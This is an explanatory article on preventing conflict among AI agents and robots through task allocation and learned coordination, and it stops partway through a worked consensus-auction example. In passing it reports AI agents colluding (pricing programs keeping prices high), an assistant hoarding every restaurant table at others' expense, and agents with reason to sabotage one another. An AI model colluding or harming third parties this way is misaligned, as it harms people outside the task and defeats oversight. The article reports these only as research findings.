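# Preventing conflict between AI agents: external task allocation and learned coordination

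## What agent conflict is and the two ways to prevent it

A multi-agent system is a group of artificial agents that act in the same environment, such as robots in a warehouse or language-model programs that edit the same code. Working in parallel can let the group finish faster than one agent could, but it also makes agent conflict possible. Agent conflict is any case in which agents' choices obstruct one another. For example, two robots may drive to the same shelf, or one program may overwrite a file that another has just finished. Engineers can prevent conflict in two broad ways. They can use a mechanism outside the agents to decide which agent does what, or they can train the agents to coordinate without one.

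### Agents, tasks and assignments

An agent observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word only for systems that are fairly autonomous and goal-directed. It uses "principal" for the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts.

An agent's policy is the rule, often a neural network, that turns its observations into actions. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it as a function from the agent's own history (what it has seen and done so far) to an action or to a probability for each action. A joint policy consists of one such function per agent. Because each agent acts only on its own history, it can make a good choice given what it knows and still get in a teammate's way.

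The usual definition of "task" comes from robotics. Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, define a task as a subgoal that the team needs for its overall goal and that a robot can achieve independently of the other subgoals. They admit that independence is a strong assumption. It rules out jobs in which one step must be finished before another can start, such as building walls before a roof.

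An assignment states which agent does which task. Suppose three robots, R1, R2 and R3, have to carry out tasks A, B and C, and that each pairing has a cost, say minutes of driving:

| Robot | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| R2 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| R3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The variable x(i, j) is 1 if robot i gets task j and 0 if it does not. If each task goes to exactly one robot, then x(R1, j) + x(R2, j) + x(R3, j) = 1 for every task j. If each robot also gets exactly one task, then x(i, A) + x(i, B) + x(i, C) = 1 for every robot i.

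If each robot picks the task with the lowest value in its own row, all three pick A. The sum for A is then 3 and the sums for B and C are 0, so two robots make a wasted trip and two tasks stay undone. This happens even though every robot read its row correctly. There are six possible one-to-one assignments, and no robot can tell from its own row which one has the lowest total for the team.

### Three kinds of conflict

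The pile-up at A is a case of agents choosing the same task. Software agents do this too. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) let teams of language-model agents choose their own programming subtasks. Some agents chose the same subtask and blocked each other, or spent whole rounds exchanging messages about who should do what. Others overwrote a teammate's file. The file conflicts did not occur when the researchers assigned the subtasks beforehand.

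Agents with different tasks can still compete for a resource, such as a doorway, a charging point or a database. The textbook case is the Dining Philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra posed in 1965. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs the forks on both sides to eat. If they all take the left fork at the same moment, each waits for a neighbour who is also waiting. Engineers call this circular wait a deadlock.

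*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers problem in groups of five. When the agents moved simultaneously and could not talk, the share of episodes that ended in deadlock ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in 13.3% of episodes. The models date from 2025 and the samples are small, at 20 or 30 episodes each, but the explanation does not depend on the model. Identical agents with identical views tend to make identical choices, which in this problem leads to deadlock. Acting at random makes their choices differ by chance, and a written rule can make them differ by design. When a prompt told even-numbered philosophers to reach right first and odd-numbered ones to reach left, Gemini 2.5 Flash did not deadlock in any of its 20 episodes.

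The remaining kind of conflict comes from incompatible goals. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This helps the user but leaves no tables for anyone else. Hammond and colleagues also cite GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Dividing the work better does little to help such agents while each still gains by taking more, and some may have reason to sabotage the others.

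Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' objectives, a grouping that cuts across the kinds just described. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same objective. Conflict, in their narrower sense, is failure among agents whose objectives differ but are not wholly opposed, where one agent could have done better without making any other worse off. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as pricing programs that learn to keep prices high. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, lists the same three categories.

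Their test for miscoordination requires the agents to have identical preferences over outcomes, not just symmetric ones. Two teammates who win or lose together have identical preferences, whereas two agents that each want to win the same prize have symmetric ones. The pile-up at A is therefore miscoordination if the designer scores all three robots on the team's total cost. If each robot earns credit only for the tasks it finishes itself, the robots are rivals for A, and the pile-up is a conflict in the narrow sense. The difference matters for the remedy because only the rivals have a reason to lie about their costs.

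Identical goals alone don't prevent conflict between agents. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment in which one copy of GPT-3.5 was trained on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Either convention works when all drivers share it, but together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

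### How agents that pass alone fail together

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, put this pattern into a formula. Let F be a specification, a test that a behaviour either passes or fails. Let π₁ to πₙ be the policies of the n agents and π their joint policy. A property is emergent if

F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ F(π₂) ∧ … ∧ F(πₙ)

where ∧ means "and". The right-hand side is true when every agent passes alone. The dangerous case is the one in which it is true and the left-hand side is false, so that the team fails a test that every member passes. The inequality also covers the happier reverse, as when two robots lift a crate that neither could lift alone.

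Altmann and colleagues trace the gap to how engineers build such systems. The designer has a specification for the whole team but can rarely give it to an individual agent, which sees only part of the world. So the designer splits it into local specifications, one per agent, usually in the form of rewards and observations. Together, these only approximate the original, and problems arise from what the split leaves out, typically the other agents.

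In one clear example, two rooms are joined by a single door, with one agent in each room and each agent's target in the opposite one. An agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 50 for reaching its target. An agent on its own correctly takes the shortest path through the door. But the two start at the same distance from the door, so when both are present they arrive together and block each other until the run stops at 30 steps. This happened both to agents that planned their routes and to agents that had learned by trial and error.

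Each agent in that world had its own target from the start, so no two agents had the same task, but the team still failed. An allocator that only hands out tasks would not have helped, because the team also needed a way to decide which agent would go through the door first.

The researchers repaired the fault by making the two routes unequal. They had one learning agent make a short detour to an extra tile, and the pair reached both targets in 13 steps on average. For the planning agents, they distorted the cost of the floor squares, which brought the average to 16.8 steps. Both repairs relied on knowing in advance where the agents would meet. Even with that knowledge and in tiny worlds, training converged in only 6 of 10 attempts. In a second world, where two agents collect coins, the problem was the duplicate choice instead. In 15 of 20 random layouts, one agent trailed the other from coin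 to coin and collected none.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves by construction that two agents can each be safe on every input and still be unsafe as a system. The counterexample in *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) needs only three capabilities. A forbidden capability requires two others at once, and each of two agents has one of them, so neither agent can reach it alone but the pair can. These proofs show that certifying each agent as safe cannot guarantee that the team is safe, but they don't show how often real teams fail. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the assembled system in a sandbox over many rounds of interaction, since these failures often take time to build up.

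### The two remedies

An external allocation layer is a mechanism outside the agents' own policies that assigns tasks to agents. The component that computes the assignment is the allocator. *MATE-BT* (2026), a control framework for mixed robot teams, has a simple allocator. At every tick of the control loop, it goes through the possible robot–task pairs from most to least promising, gives each robot at most one task, and closes a task once it has its maximum number of robots. If the maximum for task A is one, the allocator cannot send two robots there, even if both would otherwise have chosen it.

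Learned coordination comes from the agents' trained policies, and nothing outside the agents assigns tasks at run time. A robot that has practised with its teammates might learn to leave A alone when another robot is closer to A.

Gerkey and Matarić made an earlier version of this distinction in 2004, between intentional cooperation, in which robots explicitly negotiate or allocate tasks, and emergent coordination, in which order arises from the robots' interactions. They preferred intentional cooperation because the exact behaviour of emergent systems is hard or impossible to predict and because people should find it easier to work with robots that cooperate deliberately. They acknowledged that the debate was open, since robots had successfully pushed boxes together under both approaches. Their preference applied only to how tasks are allocated. Once a robot has a task, it may carry it out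 in any way, and this freedom produced the jam at the door.

Some arrangements don't fit neatly into either method. The DPBench prompts, for example, include a fork rule that the designer worked out in advance and each agent applies itself. No outside mechanism allocates forks during the meal, and the agents didn't learn the rule through training.

### Who decides, where, and with what force

Any scheme for preventing conflict must specify who decides which agent does a task, where the computation runs, and whether anything stops an agent that ignores the result. These choices can vary independently. Different fields use "centralized" to mean different things, so it is often unclear which choice the word describes.

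In machine learning, "centralized" often describes training. In centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE), which Amato describes as the most common approach, the learning process uses information about the whole team. Each agent then acts on its own observations, with no need for a central controller. In centralized execution, which Amato treats separately, one policy chooses every agent's actions. This gives tighter control but scales badly, because ten robots with five possible actions each have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, joint actions at every step.

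Researchers who plan routes for many robots use "centralized" and "decentralized" to describe where the computation happens. In *Where Paths Collide* (2025), a survey of that field, a centralized planner is a single program that has every robot's position and goal and computes collision-free paths for all of them. In a decentralized system, each robot plans its own path with only partial information.

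The third meaning is authority. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a team of language-model agents centralized when a controller does all the planning, assignment and review. They vary authority with a parameter d, which runs from 0, where the controller handles the whole request, to 1, where the agents handle it among themselves. At intermediate values, a coordinator splits the request into pieces and sends each piece to the centralized or the decentralized branch with a set probability. In five of six test settings, some intermediate value gave higher average accuracy than either endpoint. This is weaker evidence for intermediate values than it seems, because the researchers tried thirteen of them against two endpoints, with two or three runs of each, so the intermediate values had far more chances to produce the best score by luck.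 The best value also changed from one subject area to another.

In practice, a system's authority and computation can be distributed differently. FEE's *What does decentralization really mean*, an article about software in general, distinguishes the number of computers a system runs on from the number of people or organisations that control them. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a manager agent that invites bids from its workers before it delegates. The manager keeps the authority, but the workers' bids influence its choice.

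Auctions are the clearest example of how task allocation can be external without being central. *Market-Based Multirobot Coordination* (Dias, Zlot and colleagues, 2005) surveys robot markets in which each robot estimates its own cost for a task and bids, and a fixed rule picks the winners. The rule is separate from the policies that control how the robots drive and lift, so the auction is an external allocation layer, even though much of the computation happens on the robots. A consensus auction doesn't even have an auctioneer, because neighbouring robots pass bids to one another until they agree on who has won. The paper places markets between a single planner and purely local rules. A single planner can in theory find the best solution, but it rarely copes with large teams and may be a single point of failure. Purely local rules are fast and robust but can produce a poor result for the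 team as a whole.

Locks or permissions make an assignment binding by preventing an agent from acting on a task it did not receive. Without them, R2 can still drive to A after an allocator sends it elsewhere. In 2005, Dias and colleagues listed penalties for robots that break their contracts among the unsolved challenges. Promises between agents are weaker still. When Hasan and BusiReddyGari gave the Gemini philosophers three rounds of discussion before each move, the agents did what they had announced only 76.2% of the time. Deadlock still fell from 90% of episodes to none of 20, so non-binding promises may be enough for agents with a common goal. Relying on them would be risky if the agents' goals differ or one agent is faulty.

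Binding assignments also have drawbacks. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that teams with fixed assignments lost more time to slow members, because a faster agent could not take over unfinished work. And a lock protects only the resource it covers. In the philosophers' game, the environment always gave a contested fork to exactly one agent, and no neighbour could take it away. The agents still deadlocked, each holding one fork, because nothing had allocated the forks in pairs.

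## Central assignment and auctions

In the three-robot example, every robot chose task A because each compared only the costs in its own row. An allocator that has all three rows can compare whole assignments and pick the one with the lowest total cost, either by solving an optimisation problem on one computer or by running an auction in which the robots bid for tasks.

### The assignment problem

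Let c(i, j) be the cost of sending robot i to task j, and let x(i, j) mark who gets what, as before. The assignment problem is to choose the x values that minimise

Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j) x(i, j)

subject to two constraints: Σᵢ x(i, j) = 1 for every task j, and Σⱼ x(i, j) = 1 for every robot i.

The first constraint rules out duplicated and neglected tasks, including the pile-up at A, where the sums were 3, 0 and 0. The second stops the allocator from giving every task to one low-cost robot. Neither constraint depends on the costs, so an allocator with badly wrong costs may produce a high-cost assignment but will never assign a task twice. Bertsekas (1979) uses a looser form with "at most 1" in place of "exactly 1". This still prevents duplicates but lets some robots or tasks go unmatched, which suits teams with unequal numbers of robots and tasks.

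Researchers often maximise value instead of minimising cost. Gerkey and Matarić define a robot's utility for a task as the expected quality of its work minus the expected cost, or zero if the robot cannot do the task or the cost would exceed the quality. A robot that delivers quality 20 at cost 10 therefore has the same utility as one that delivers quality 15 at cost 5.

With three robots, an allocator can check all six assignments. With ten robots there are 3,628,800, and with twenty there are more than two billion billion. The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best assignment without listing them all. It relies on every assignment using exactly one entry from each row of the cost table. Subtracting 2 from every entry in R1's row therefore lowers every assignment's total by 2 and leaves their ranking unchanged. The same is true of columns.

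In the example, the lowest costs in the three rows are 2, 3 and 4. After the method subtracts these from their rows, the lowest entries in the three columns are 0, 2 and 3. Subtracting those as well leaves this table:

| Robot | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| R2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| R3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R2's only zero is at A, so R2 takes A. R1's only remaining zero is then at B, which leaves C for R3. This assignment totals zero in the reduced table, and no assignment can total less because no entry is negative. Its total in the original table is the sum of the amounts subtracted, 2 + 3 + 4 + 2 + 3 = 14 minutes.

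If the zeros don't allow a full assignment, the method covers all of them with as few horizontal and vertical lines as possible and finds the smallest uncovered entry. It subtracts that number from every uncovered entry and adds it to every entry where two lines cross. This creates a new zero without making any entry negative. The method repeats these steps until the zeros allow a full assignment.

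For m robots and n tasks, the running time grows in proportion to mn². If there are as many tasks as robots, this is n³, so doubling both requires about eight times as much computation. Gerkey and Matarić timed the method on a 700 MHz Pentium III, an ordinary processor at the time. It solved problems with tens of robots in under a millisecond and with 300 robots in under a second, so a central solver was already fast enough in 2004 to run inside a robot team's control loop.

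Many robot teams of that period used a greedy rule instead. It assigns the best robot–task pair, removes both from the list and repeats. In the example, it assigns A to R1 (2 minutes), then B to R3 (6 minutes), which leaves C for R2 (9 minutes). The total is 17 minutes. Giving A to R1 rather than R2 saved one minute, but it kept R1 from B, the task where R1 had the largest advantage over the other robots.

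Gerkey and Matarić note that the greedy rule always achieves at least half of the best possible total value. There is no similar guarantee when the goal is to minimize total cost. Suppose one robot's costs for two tasks are 1 and 2, and another's are 2 and 100. The greedy rule gives the first task to the first robot, which leaves the second robot with the task that costs 100. The total is 101, while the other assignment costs 4. They also report anecdotal evidence that the rule does very well on real robot problems, where such uneven costs are rare. But a small team has little reason to accept an approximate answer when the exact one takes less than a millisecond to compute.

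### Which allocation problems are hard

The assignment problem is the simplest case of multi-robot task allocation (MRTA), the problem of assigning tasks to the members of a robot team. Gerkey and Matarić's 2004 taxonomy classifies MRTA problems by whether a robot can do one task at a time or several, and whether a task needs one robot or several. It also distinguishes instantaneous assignment, in which the allocator makes only the present assignment, from time-extended assignment, in which it plans a sequence of tasks for each robot.

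| Robots | Tasks | Instantaneous assignment | Time-extended assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task | Single-robot | The assignment problem: solvable in cubic time | Scheduling: NP-hard |
| Single-task | Multi-robot | Dividing robots into separate teams: NP-hard | Forming teams and scheduling them: NP-hard |
| Multi-task | Single-robot | Team division with robots and tasks swapped: NP-hard | Team scheduling with robots and tasks swapped: NP-hard |
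| Multi-task | Multi-robot | Forming teams that may overlap: NP-hard | Scheduling teams that may overlap: NP-hard |

Seven of the eight types are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case of them exactly in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

Tasks that need several robots are hard to allocate because the value of a team is not the sum of its members' values. If a task requires a laser scanner, any team without one is worth nothing for that task. The allocator may therefore need a separate value for every possible team, and twenty robots can form more than a million teams. Time-extended problems are hard because the allocator must both divide the tasks among the robots and schedule them.

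Hardness in this sense concerns the worst case. Airlines face the team-division problem when they schedule crews, and researchers have developed good approximate methods for this scheduling. Gerkey and Matarić report that these methods handled problems with hundreds of rows and columns in at most tens of seconds on mid-1990s workstations. For time-extended problems with single-robot tasks, they suggest solving the first round of assignments exactly, then giving each remaining task to the best available robot as robots become free. The result is closer to the optimum when fewer tasks remain after the first round.

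The 2004 taxonomy assumes that a robot's cost for one task doesn't depend on any other assignment. *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* (Korsah, Stentz and Dias, 2013) drops that assumption and classifies problems by which other assignments a cost depends on. If there are no dependencies, the table above applies. With in-schedule dependencies, a robot's cost for a task depends on its other tasks. For example, a robot may have less distance to travel to C if it has just visited B. These dependencies alone make the problem NP-hard, because finding the shortest route for even one robot is a version of the travelling salesperson problem.

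With cross-schedule dependencies, the cost also depends on what other robots do and when. For example, a search robot may have to wait until another robot has cleared rubble from a doorway. Complex dependencies arise when a job can be divided into tasks in several ways and the best division depends on which robots would do them. One large robot could clear the rubble as a single task, or three small ones could each clear a section. The allocator then has to choose the tasks and their assignment together.

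### Contract Net: announce, bid, award, report

A solver needs all the costs in one place. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, proposed a way to assign tasks without collecting the costs centrally. His system is a network of computers, or nodes, that share no memory and exchange messages. A node with a task to assign becomes the manager for that task, and the node that carries it out becomes the contractor. Roles are set separately for each task, so a node can manage one task while working on another.

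Smith's example is a simulated network of sensors that tracks vehicles over a large area. Node 25 can process signals but has no sensors, so it needs data from other nodes. As the manager of the task, it first broadcasts an announcement with four parts: a short description of the task, including the manager's position; the conditions a bidder must meet, here having a sensor and being in area A; the information a bid must contain; and a deadline. The conditions reduce message traffic by keeping unsuitable nodes from bidding.

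Each sensor node that meets the conditions ranks the announcements it has received by its distance from each manager, since a nearby manager is easier to reach. It waits until just before the nearest manager's deadline, in case a closer one makes an announcement, and then bids. Node 42's bid gives its position and lists three sensors.

The manager, node 25, compares the bids by how well the sensors are spread over its area and whether they are of different types, whereas the bidders used distance. It sends node 42 an award that names two of the three sensors. A manager may make an award as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives, which saves waiting, but a better bid may come in later.

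The contractor then does the work and reports the result to the manager, which is responsible for monitoring the task and processing the result. If the task is too big, the contractor can divide it and announce the parts, becoming the manager of those smaller contracts. A large job can therefore spread through the network without any node planning all of it.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the manager considers only one task at a time. Suppose it announces tasks A, B and C in turn and gives each to the free robot with the lowest bid. If A comes first, R1 wins it and the total is 17, whichever task follows. If B comes first, R1 wins B, R2 gets A and R3 gets C, for the optimal total of 14. Three of the six possible orders lead to 14 and three lead to 17, and the manager can't tell which orders lead to 14 until it has seen all the bids.

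When tasks arrive over time, the manager doesn't choose their order. MURDOCH, an earlier auction system by Gerkey and Matarić, gives each new task to the fittest free robot and never reassigns it. They state that this achieves at least a third of the value possible if all the tasks were known beforehand, and that no other rule can guarantee more without reassignment or a forecast. The bound comes from a 1993 theorem by Kalyanasundaram and Pruhs about values that behave like distances, and it does not hold for arbitrary values. For example, suppose one robot is worth 2 on the first task and 100 on the second, while another is worth 1 and 0. MURDOCH gives the first task to the first robot, which leaves the second task to the other robot and yields a total of 2. Swapping the two tasks would have yielded 101.

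The protocol also leaves open how much a node should bid. Vidal, in *Contract Net Task Allocation*, gives marginal cost as a simple choice. If a robot already has the set of tasks T, its marginal cost for a new task t is

c(T together with t) − c(T)

that is, the extra cost that t adds to the work it has already accepted. A robot that will pass C on its way to B can bid very little for C, even if C is far from where the robot is now.

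### Sequential single-item auctions

Marginal costs matter most when each robot can take several tasks. In each round of a sequential single-item auction, every robot bids on every open task. The auctioneer awards only the task with the lowest bid, and all robots recalculate their bids to account for that award before the next round.

Suppose robot X is at position 0 in a straight corridor, robot Y is at position 20, and the robots must visit two places, P at 9 and Q at 11. If the auctioneer auctions both places at once, X wins P and Y wins Q, each with a bid of 9, so the robots travel 18 units in total. In a sequential auction, those same two bids tie in the first round. If X wins P, it can reach Q by travelling 2 more units, so it bids 2 against Y's 9 and wins Q as well. The total is then 11 units, the lowest possible.

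That outcome is best only if the goal is to minimize the team's total travel. If the goal is to finish as early as possible, the robots should split the work, because both are then done after 9 units instead of 11. The auction can produce this split if each robot instead bids the full length of its route, including the new place. In the second round, X then bids 11 for Q and Y wins with 9.

Such auctions are attractive because an exact solution is usually impractical to compute. *Simple Auctions with Performance Guarantees for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Lagoudakis, Berhault and colleagues, 2004) showed that finding the allocation with the least total travel is NP-hard even when the robots have a complete map. *Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing* (Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2005) proved guarantees for several bidding rules and team goals. If the goal is to minimize total travel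 and each robot bids the extra travel a task would add to its route, the total is at most twice the minimum.

The factor of two comes from comparing each winning bid with the shortest link between a place already on a robot's route (including the robots' starting points) and a place still unsold. A robot can always add the new place by driving there along that link and back, which adds at most twice the link's length to its route. The winning bid in each round is therefore at most twice the length of the shortest link. The total length of these links over all rounds is at most that of the shortest network connecting every place to some robot's starting point. The optimal routes also form such a network, so they are at least as long as the shortest one. The argument assumes that distances are the same in both directions and that detours are never shorter than direct paths.

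The guarantees are much weaker for other goals. When the goal is to finish as early as possible, the 2005 bound is twice the number of robots, so with ten robots the auction's plan could in principle take twenty times as long as the best plan. This bound describes only the worst case, but it gives a designer little assurance for a large team.

A related guarantee applies when robots maximise value. Rossano, Lim and How (2025) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* that auctions of this kind achieve at least 50% of the optimal value if returns diminish, meaning that a task never becomes more valuable because the team has taken on other tasks. Cross-schedule dependencies can violate this condition. For example, clearing rubble is worth more once the team has decided to search the room behind it.

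Results in practice are also mixed. *Task Allocation in Mobile Robot Fleets* (Meseguer Valenzuela and Blanes Noguera, 2025), a review of 52 publications, describes decentralized methods as the better choice for large fleets because a central allocator's computing load grows with the fleet. But it also describes a 2023 warehouse comparison by Teck and colleagues in which a sequential auction scaled worse and led to more travel than two other selection methods. Unlike the auction, one of those methods considered how each choice would affect later travel.

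### Bertsekas's auction

Unlike a sequential auction, the auction that Dimitri Bertsekas designed in 1979 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology can take back an award, and it can find the exact optimum of the assignment problem. Each task has a price, which starts at zero in the simplest version. A robot without a task bids on the task with the highest net value, which is the task's value to that robot minus the task's current price. The bidder takes the task from any robot that holds it, and that robot then bids again.

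Bertsekas, in *Auction Algorithms*, sets the price increase at

γ = v − w + ε

where v is the bidder's best net value, w is its second-best, and ε is a small positive number. Raising the price by v − w would make the bidder indifferent between its first and second choices. The extra ε prevents a stalemate. If three robots compete for two equally good tasks, v − w is zero, and without ε they could take the tasks from one another forever at unchanged prices.

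In the three-robot example, let the value of a task be 10 minus its cost. R1's values for A, B and C are then 8, 6 and 1, R2's are 7, 2 and 1, and R3's are 6, 4 and 3. Every full assignment contains three pairs, so its total value is 30 minus its total cost, and the most valuable assignment is also the cheapest. With ε = 0.25, the auction takes five bids:

| Bid | Robot | Net values of A, B, C | Price increase | New price | Result |
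|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 | 8, 6, 1 | 8 − 6 + 0.25 = 2.25 | A: 2.25 | R1 gets A |
| 2 | R2 | 4.75, 2, 1 | 4.75 − 2 + 0.25 = 3 | A: 5.25 | R2 takes A from R1 |
| 3 | R3 | 0.75, 4, 3 | 4 − 3 + 0.25 = 1.25 | B: 1.25 | R3 gets B |
| 4 | R1 | 2.75, 4.75, 1 | 4.75 − 2.75 + 0.25 = 2.25 | B: 3.5 | R1 takes B from R3 |
| 5 | R3 | 0.75, 0.5, 3 | 3 − 0.75 + 0.25 = 2.5 | C: 2.5 | R3 gets C |

R2 ends with A, R1 with B and R3 with C, for a total cost of 14. R2 makes the decisive second bid, raising the price of A to 5.25 because it has no good alternative. At that price, R1 does better by switching to B, which is a good alternative for it. R1 never sees R2's costs, but it can get the information it needs about them from the price.

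The auction must end because every bid raises a price by at least ε. Once a task receives a bid, some robot always holds it, so a robot can be without a task only while some task has had no bids. The prices of the contested tasks eventually rise so high that the remaining robot prefers the task with no bids.

When bidding stops, each robot's net value for its own task is within ε of the best it could get at the final prices. With n robots, the total value is therefore within nε of the optimum. If all the values are whole numbers and ε is less than 1/n, the gap is a whole number less than 1, so it is zero and the assignment is optimal. In the example, nε is 0.75.

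The final prices can also be used to check that the assignment is optimal. They add up to 11.25. At these prices, the best net values available to the robots are 2.75 for R1, 1.75 for R2 and 0.75 for R3, which add up to 5.25. Any assignment's total value equals the three prices plus the robots' net values for the tasks they hold, so no assignment can be worth more than 16.5. The auction's assignment is worth 16, and total values are whole numbers, so no other assignment is worth more.

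A larger ε reduces the number of bids but can give a worse result. With ε = 4, R1's first bid would raise the price of A to 6. R2 would then prefer B, R3 would take C, and the auction would stop after three bids at a total cost of 17. For many types of problem, the number of rounds is roughly proportional to the largest value divided by ε. *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions* (Bertsekas, 2023) describes the slow cases as price wars, in which bidders repeatedly raise prices on the same few objects. The usual remedy is ε-scaling, which means running the auction with a large ε first and then repeating it with smaller ones, starting each time from the previous run's prices.

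The choice between this auction and a central solver depends partly on communication. Gerkey and Matarić estimate that central assignment takes about n² messages to collect the costs, while an auction usually needs far fewer. But they favoured central assignment for teams of up to about 200 robots, because its computation is faster and wireless messages are themselves slow. The auction tolerates delay well. Bertsekas explains that it still works if robots bid at arbitrary times using outdated prices, which is useful in auctions without an auctioneer.

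### What a correct assignment leaves unsolved

All these methods take the cost table as given and assume that robots report their costs honestly. Even honest estimates can be wrong because sensors are noisy and conditions change, so Gerkey and Matarić call an allocation optimal only relative to the information in the system. In the example, the best assignment takes 14 minutes and the second-best ones take 17, so an error of less than 3 minutes in any single entry does not change the choice. A larger error, or several small ones together, can change it. If a blocked aisle means that R2 needs 12 minutes to reach A instead of 3, the chosen assignment takes 23 minutes in total, 6 more than the greedy one.

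Some tasks, or their requirements, may also be unknown when the allocator makes the assignment. Rossano and colleagues study a disaster in which debris may block search robots, which then need help from a debris-clearing robot. Sending a clearing robot with every search robot wastes most of the clearing robots, but waiting until a search robot gets stuck may bring help too late.

Their auction instead gives a clearing robot extra reward for choosing ordinary work near an uncertain search task, so that it does useful work while staying close enough to help. In simulated missions with deadlines, this raised the expected value by up to 15% over sending robots in pairs. A second version, for unpredicted trouble, treats slow progress on a task as a sign that the robot may need help and starts moving other robots before the need is certain. In simulation, this gained up to 18% over waiting for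 confirmation. The method requires either a probability that each task will need help or a measure of how much progress a robot should be making.

Robots with the right tasks and accurate costs can still block each other, like the two agents at the door. Suppose that R1, on its way to B, meets R3, on its way to C, in a corridor too narrow for both, and that this delays the team by 4 minutes. The real total is then 18 minutes, worse than the 17 minutes of an assignment that keeps the two apart. The solver can't account for the delay because it depends on the combination of trips, and the table has only one entry per robot and task. An allocator could add a cost for each combination of choices, but the assignment problem with such costs is NP-hard.

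Fleet engineers therefore usually treat the corridor as a separate problem. Meseguer Valenzuela and Blanes Noguera divide fleet management into task allocation, path planning and motion control, with each stage using the previous one's output. This keeps each stage manageable, but the allocator may keep choosing assignments that the path planner can only carry out slowly. Robots can also learn the effects of congestion from experience. Gerkey and Matarić describe an experiment by Dahl, Matarić and Sukhatme in which robots carried goods along a choice of roads. Each robot kept its own running estimate of how good each road was, and traffic from the others lowered that estimate. The team did better than one without learning, although the robots sent no messages to each other.

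Recomputing the assignment as conditions change can correct many of these errors, but switching tasks takes time. Suppose the team has started on the greedy assignment and the allocator then finds the optimal one. The new plan is 3 minutes shorter, not counting switching time, but all three robots have to change tasks. If each loses more than a minute by turning round, the team would have done better to keep the original assignment. Frequent recalculation makes this worse, because small changes in noisy estimates can send two robots back and forth between the same two tasks.

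Robot football teams met this problem early because they reconsider each player's role about ten times a second. Gerkey and Matarić describe a rule by Weigel and colleagues that lets two robots exchange roles only if both would gain. This reduces needless swaps but can block changes that would help the team. In the example, R1 needs 2 minutes under the greedy assignment and 4 under the optimal one, so the rule would prevent the change. Rossano and colleagues judge each swap by its effect on the whole team's score and reject those that gain less than a small threshold. For a team already on the move, that threshold would have to be at least as large as the loss from making the change.

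## Auctions without an auctioneer

If an auctioneer fails, or the robots drive out of its radio range, the robots stop receiving tasks. A consensus auction avoids this by having no auctioneer. Each robot keeps its own record of the highest bid on every task and corrects the record by exchanging messages with its neighbours.

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced two auctions of this kind. Each robot holds at most one task in the consensus-based auction algorithm (CBAA) and a list of tasks in the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA). *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (Perone and Hays, 2026) adapted CBBA for satellites that share the work of tracking nearby objects. In simulation, the adapted version gave a better trade-off between fuel use and tracking accuracy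 than existing methods, and it needed no central supervisor.

### One task per robot

In CBAA, a robot considers the tasks for which its own value exceeds the highest bid in its record. It picks the one with the highest value and bids that value. It then sends its record to its neighbours. Each neighbour compares this record with its own and keeps the higher bid for each task. A robot that is outbid gives up the task and chooses again.

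In the three-robot example, where a task's value is 10 minus its cost, all three robots first bid on A, and R1 wins with a bid of 8 against R2's 7 and R3's 6. R2 and R3 then both bid on B, and R3 wins with a bid of 4 against R2's 2. R2 takes C, which gives the same assignment as the greedy rule and a total of 17 minutes. Unlike in Bertsekas's auction, R2 cannot raise its bid for A to reflect how poor its alternatives are.

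### Building and releasing a bundle

CBBA alternates between two phases, which *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) describes in detail. In the first phase, each robot builds a bundle, an ordered list of tasks it plans to do. Its bid for each task not yet in the bundle is the marginal gain, the amount its total score would rise if it added the task at the best point in its route. The robot adds the task with the largest gain among those it can win, then recalculates the remaining gains and repeats until the bundle is full or it can win nothing more. The bundle lists tasks in the order the robot chose them, which may differ from the order in which it will drive to them.

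In the second phase, each robot sends its neighbours its tables of winning bids and winners, and the time it last had news of each teammate. A robot that has lost a task drops it and every task it added afterwards.

A small example shows both phases. Robots X and Y share a straight corridor, with X at position 0 and Y at position 6. Task P is at 4 and task Q is at −5. A task earns 20 points, minus one point for each minute before a robot reaches it. The robots travel one unit per minute. For simplicity, each robot adds new tasks only at the end of its route.

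| Step | Robot X | Robot Y | Winning bids on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, build | P for 16, then Q for 7 | P for 18, then Q for 9 | X and Y each list themselves as winner of both |
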